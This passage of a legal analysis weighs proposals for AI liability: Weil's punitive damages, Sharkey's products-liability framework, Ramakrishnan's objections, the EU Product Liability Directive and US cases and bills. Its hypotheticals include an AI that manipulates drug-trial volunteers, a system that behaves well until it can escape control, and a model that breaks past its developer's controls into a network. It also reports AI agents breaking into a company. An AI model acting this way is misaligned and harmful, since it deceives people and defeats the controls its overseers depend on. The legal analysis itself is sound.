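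The award depends heavily on how common the smaller accidents are. If nothing else in the illustration changes, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of a payable accident | Payable accidents per disaster | Punitive damages needed | Ratio to the $10 million in compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $100 billion | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | 100,000 to 1 |

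Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. Few companies could pay an award of that size, and hardly any could pay a trillion dollars. Weil accepts that his method has this limit. He writes that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they probably won't lead developers to reduce the most extreme risks.

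He would also scale each award to how much the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would reduce the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system with the same flaw might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Fixing the flaw would reduce both dangers, so the award should be large. By the same logic, an accident caused by a delivery robot's bad brakes would lead to little or no punitive award, because better brakes don't make a catastrophe less likely.

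Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil would let them, with help from expert witnesses, choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person should have reached. That range could be enormous, and so could the variation in awards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024, republished by the Institute for Law & AI), he replies that every program to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. That is true, but a jury has to turn a rough estimate into a sum of money, while a regulator can respond to one by ordering more tests.

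### Legal limits on punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless, or not careless at all, would not owe them. Weil concedes in his summary that courts could not drop this requirement for AI alone, and he thinks legislation is the more likely route. The requirement may matter less in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages under existing law if it released a dangerous model and then argued in its defense that it had no way to reduce the risk.

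The Constitution is a harder limit, because legislatures can't override it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation. It said few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process. In the illustration, a punitive award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than a thousandth of what Weil's method requires.

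Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred, but older case law offers his proposal some support. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, and the lead opinion noted that the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The Court limited that support in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). It said that the potential harm at issue in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff, and it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Nearly all of the million potential victims in the illustration would be outside the case.

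### Sharkey's societal damages and her regulator

Sharkey's early work on punitive damages partly overlaps with Weil's. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, a 2003 article in the Yale Law Journal, she argued that such awards could compensate for harm a defendant has done to people other than the plaintiff. Many victims never sue, so a company that compensates only those who do will take too few precautions. Some states already take a share of punitive awards for public use, and Sharkey saw these laws as an early form of her idea. Weil's 2024 draft would similarly put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

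But Sharkey's argument concerns absent victims who have already been injured and whom a court could in principle count, while Weil wants to charge for a disaster that has no victims yet. *Philip Morris* is a problem for both scholars, though Sharkey can answer that her version compensates people and does not punish.

For disasters that have not happened, Sharkey's framework relies on a regulator that reviews AI before release. Weil doubts that any rules short of a global ban on models above a certain capability could ensure safety, because nobody yet knows how to make such models safe. The two approaches could also conflict. If a regulator had weighed the catastrophic risk and approved the model anyway, a court that followed Sharkey's preemption rule might have to reject the punitive damages Weil proposes.

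### If no warning comes

In comments on Weil's summary of his framework on the online forum LessWrong, readers suggested that a disaster might come without a smaller accident first as a warning. Weil agreed that his framework would not work well if developers expected such warnings to be rare. The insurance requirement is partly meant for that situation. If there were strong reasons to think warnings unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release, on the model of the FDA. An agency with that power would be close to the regulator Sharkey wants from the start.

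A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. If a minor deception could cost it $100 billion, it might train its model to avoid the lies that users notice and leave the underlying tendency to deceive in place. This would remove warnings that courts and regulators could learn from. Weil acknowledges the problem and cites it as the reason for weighting awards so heavily by the link between the two risks. The weighting helps only if a court can tell which precautions would have reduced the larger risk.

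Liability also does little to encourage work whose benefits a company can't keep for itself, which is the first limit Weil (2024) identifies in *The limits of liability*. Safety research is the main example. Its results help every developer, so each has an incentive to leave it to others. Weil suggests encouraging such work with prizes and government subsidies.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, even though they collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft seems implausible, but a general rule of strict liability would require it. Such a rule could also make a chatbot less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe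 doses of a medicine would have a reason to make its model refuse too many questions.

Weil replies that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision whether to answer any particular question, because refusing would still save the developer money. Weil's rule is narrower than the one in these examples, since it covers only harm that arises from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw that line. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own may be abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complex software is harder to classify, because defenders also need that skill.

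He also argues that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company faces bankruptcy. One of his examples is a company with $5 billion in assets that risks causing a $200 billion disaster. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

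Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than its $5 billion. Moving from the basic program to the advanced one costs $40 million and reduces the expected harm by $1 billion, but it reduces the company's expected loss by only $25 million. A company that considers only its own losses therefore stops at the basic program. Under negligence, a jury might find that a company with a better program took reasonable care, and the company would then owe nothing.

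Weil designed his punitive damages for this problem, so the objection applies mainly to strict liability on its own. But the company's assets also limit the punitive damages it can pay. Under the basic program, the expected harm beyond the company's means is $1.95 billion. A single award of at most $5 billion could charge the company that amount in expectation only if the smaller accident had at least a 39% chance of happening.

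The two scholars also disagree about causation. Weil argues that developers should face strict liability because the opacity of AI models makes it hard to prove that a developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused an injury.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often make this easier, as Calabresi did in *Zuchowicz*. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. An appeals court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

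Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability could hurt some victims. If evidence of carelessness no longer mattered, judges might have less reason to be lenient and dismiss more cases in which it was unclear whether the model had caused the harm, though he calls this speculative.

### The invented cases under Weil's proposal

Weil's proposal adds little in the chatbot case. Offering a companion app is not obviously an abnormally dangerous activity, and teaching the app to stop agreeing with delusions might not do much to prevent a catastrophe. A large punitive award would make sense only if the user could show that the same flaw made the model dangerous in other settings. Otherwise, the user would have to rely on negligence or products liability.

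The proposal makes a bigger difference when a model is used only internally. Strict liability for a dangerous activity does not depend on a sale, so it could apply to a model that never left the company, and even a careful developer would have to pay. The insurance requirement would apply before any accident, because it covers training as well as deployment.

Financial losses are still hard to recover. The third Restatement's rule covers physical harm, including damage to property. A company that only lost business and paid for an investigation might recover nothing unless a legislature widened the rule. It would probably get no punitive damages either, because courts generally award them only on top of a successful claim for actual harm.

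If the victim could recover, the break-in would be close to Weil's ideal warning accident. The model got past its developer's controls, and stronger controls would reduce the chance of both another break-in and a much more serious escape. His formula could therefore justify an award many times larger than the victim's loss. If that loss were $10 million, the Supreme Court's usual ratio would limit punitive damages to about $90 million.

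## Laws that make software a product

Sharkey's framework leaves courts to decide, case by case, whether an AI system is a product. European Union legislators settled the question in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) by defining "product" to include software. The directive replaces a 1985 law and keeps its basic rule of strict liability for defective products.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends the definition of a product to AI systems and cloud software but excludes information. The directive therefore does not cover an e-book with a deadly mistake about mushrooms, but it probably covers an app that misidentifies a mushroom, because the software does harm when it runs. Chatbots are harder to classify because a company could argue that the information in a chatbot's answers caused the harm.

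### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers three kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

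A victim of one of these harms can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost income. Whether they can recover money for pain and suffering depends on national law. A purely financial loss, a privacy violation or discrimination is not enough for a claim. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

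The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original author is not. The exemption protects the hobbyist in Ramakrishnan's objection, as long as the hobbyist's app is open-source and non-commercial. A developer who publishes a model's weights for no commercial reason may also escape liability. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial activity. The preamble describes open-source licenses as letting anyone use, change and redistribute the software, so a model with a more restrictive license might not qualify.

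### Defects, updates and components

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large can expect, not only the product's buyers. This test is close to the standard Ramakrishnan prefers. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability, if any, to keep learning after release. According to the European Union's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

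A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. This defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has control for as long as the service runs.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can recover the full amount from either. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also becomes a manufacturer. A company that fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards and then sold it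 would probably qualify. The directive therefore explicitly covers some fine-tuners whom Sharkey can hold liable only by extending *DeVries*.

The "development risk" defense may matter most for AI. Under it, a company is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Member states can depart from this rule. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defense while Germany and the Netherlands keep it. The defense fits poorly with the preamble's statement about unexpected behavior. If a model does something nobody foresaw, a court will have to decide whether the defect was undiscoverable or whether everyone already knew that such models can behave unpredictably.

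### Help with proof

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also make certain presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut:

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes |
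|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
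| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is the most obviously useful in AI cases. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that a victim need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

These rules would help American plaintiffs less than European plaintiffs. According to the directive's preamble, national courts in Europe often require a high degree of probability, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. American courts also already order extensive disclosure. The directive moves Europe's rules on proof partway toward the American rules from which Sharkey starts.

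### Which products, and which countries

Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, while the 1985 law continues to govern older ones. The original text said "after December 9", and a correction in May 2026 closed the one-day gap. Many existing AI systems will start under the old law. However, the preamble treats a product as new if it is substantially modified, including by an update or continuous learning, so a major update could bring an existing chatbot under the new rules.

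Many countries will probably miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the 27 member states about four months beforehand:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law complete | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps only | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

Germany has since joined the first group, which now includes at least four countries. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed the law on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27. He also reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on December 4. The directive does not apply directly to disputes between private parties, so victims in late countries may have to rely on older national law for a while.

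National laws will also differ on some points. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for the presumption in difficult cases, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### Comparison with Sharkey's framework

Sharkey's functional test depends largely on mass production, which the European definition does not require. An AI agent tuned for a single law firm looks like a service under her test, but in Europe it would probably be a product because it is software. The European definition is more predictable in such cases, though courts will still have to distinguish software from information and from services performed by people.

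The two also differ on what makes a design defective. Most American courts apply the risk-utility test. A European victim can instead argue that the public was entitled to something safer, without describing a better model. But in practice, a judge may find it hard to say what safety the public can expect from a new kind of chatbot without considering what its developer could have done.

The directive differs most sharply from Sharkey's approach in how it treats regulation. Under her preemption rule, a regulator's approval can block a lawsuit. The directive treats safety rules as a minimum. Breaking one helps the victim's case, but obeying them protects a company only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Reporting dangers to a regulator therefore does not protect a company from lawsuits.

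The directive also offers less support for Sharkey's idea that lawsuits inform regulators. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, will keep a database of them. But the database won't include settlements or many lower-court decisions.

Ramakrishnan worries that companies will avoid testing. A company that never tested its model has no results to disclose, but it may gain less from not testing than it would in America, because a victim who faces excessive difficulties can still obtain a presumption. The company could also be breaking a safety rule, if one requires testing.

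### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Geistfeld, the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, wants American law to return to the consumer expectations test of section 402A. He argues that the third Restatement's alternative would punish developers for trying to make AI safe.

The third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This works for an airbag, which its maker designs to open when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If the airbag does that and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. Geistfeld says AI safety measures usually have goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any crash or harmful output then departs from the developer's intention, so the developer is strictly liable however good the system was. He calls this a "perfection tax". The same problem could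 arise under one of Ramakrishnan's proposed definitions of a malfunction, behavior that departs from the developer's specific intentions.

He thinks the consumer expectations test would avoid this. Adequately warned consumers do not expect zero risk, so an accident would not automatically count as a malfunction. His proposal is stricter than negligence, because a company's care is no defense to a true malfunction, but it would not make developers pay for every failure.

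The argument is strongest if courts treat a safety goal as the design itself. A court could instead treat the goal as an aspiration and judge the model and its safeguards under the risk-utility test, as Sharkey would. Geistfeld's solution also gives warnings a large role, and a warning does little to protect a pedestrian or the victim of a cyberattack. The European test avoids that weakness by considering the general public and limiting the effect of warnings. But it may bring back some of the perfection tax, especially if courts read the preamble's sentence on unexpected behavior broadly.

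### American courts and bills

American courts have no comparable statute to apply. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed products liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let the mother pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered the case.

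Two judges in California, each handling a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction, had already disagreed in 2023 about whether products liability claims could proceed. The state judge rejected those claims but let negligence claims continue. The federal judge assessed each platform feature separately and allowed products liability claims about some, including parental controls and age checks. In March 2026, a jury in the state litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff won a case about harmful design without establishing that a social media platform is a product, which supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence is the more dependable claim for now.

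Legislation could remove the uncertainty. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal products liability claim against developers and, in some circumstances, deployers. Congress has not passed it.

A New Jersey bill, A5607, covers only chatbots but may be stricter. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Read literally, the bill would not require a defect for liability, which would put it closer to Weil's strict liability than to Sharkey's framework or the European directive. It would also impose the perfection tax that Geistfeld wants to avoid.

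New Jersey legislators introduced A5607 on October 5, 2026, and a committee approved it on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It still needs votes in both chambers and the governor's signature. The bill follows a model drafted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* notes that the bill would expressly subject chatbots to products liability claims.

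### Ajunwa's criticisms

Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa reviewed Sharkey's Columbia essay in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. She called the proposal a useful temporary solution but doubted that products liability could protect everyone harmed by AI. Comparing her concerns with the directive can show which of them a statute can address.

Her first concern is harm that is hard to measure, such as damage to a person's reputation or demeaning portrayals of a group. The directive does little about such harm because it covers medically recognized psychological harm but leaves privacy violations and discrimination to other laws. That limit was a choice, and legislators could instead set fixed payments so that victims would not have to prove an exact loss. A5607 moves toward this by setting civil penalties of $5,000 for each violation of certain requirements.

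Ajunwa also asks whether any consumer can take on a multinational company with far more money and lawyers. A statute can help more with this. The European rules give victims access to evidence, ease their burden of proof and stop companies from excluding liability by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its EU importer or authorized representative. None of these rules pays a victim's lawyer in advance. A5607 would let successful users recover their legal fees, which might persuade more lawyers to take small cases.

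She worries most that developers will "break things and pay damages later". A liability statute can make breaking things more expensive, and the directive allows no cap on damages. But liability still works mainly after someone has been hurt. The directive, for example, makes companies liable for defects that result from missing safety updates but doesn't require them to supply updates. A legislature that wants to prevent a dangerous release also needs safety regulation. Sharkey could agree, since her framework includes a regulator and, as Jotwell's review acknowledges, she offers products liability as a stopgap.

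### The invented cases under the directive

If the companion app in the chatbot case reaches the European market after December 8, 2026, the user can sue both the deployer, as manufacturer of the app, and the developer, as manufacturer of a component. The user does not need a physical injury if a doctor recognizes the psychological harm, so the directive is more generous than American negligence law usually is.

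The user would argue that people can expect a companion app not to encourage delusions, especially if its makers intend it for lonely or vulnerable users. A disclaimer would not defeat the claim. The court might not call the conversation an "obvious malfunction", since the preamble's example of one is an exploding glass bottle. But the user could ask for the presumption that applies in difficult cases. To get it, the user would have to show that a defect probably existed and probably contributed to the injury.

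The developer's best defense may be that the deployer's design caused the problem, for example by giving the app a personality that agreed with everything. Both companies might also argue that the harm came from information. The *Garcia* judge avoided that argument by separating the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and a European court could do the same.

For internal use, the directive goes further than American products liability. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, and a product can be put into service through its first commercial use in the EU even if nobody sells it. A developer that runs its own model in a European office could therefore be liable. Januschewsky takes the more common view that internal use does not make a business a manufacturer. That view is most likely to hold for a business that only uses someone else's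 chatbot, because the directive's wording is broader for a business that builds its own. A developer that used the model only in California would have a strong argument that it never put the model into service in Europe, and a court might not regard a laboratory test as putting it into service.

Even if the developer counts as a manufacturer, the company whose network the model broke into cannot claim under the directive, because it is not an individual and the directive excludes its business data and purely financial losses. Private customers whose family photographs were stored on the network and destroyed in the break-in could claim for them if they could prove a defect and had no free way to get the photographs back.

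### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped that company. It was meant to make fault-based claims under national law easier to bring, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would not have created a new right to compensation, so the company would still have needed a national law that covered its loss.

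The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for an act covering testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough.

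The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but the fines do not compensate victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says several members of the European Parliament see the recent incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. They believe the law does not fully protect the public or European businesses when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm.
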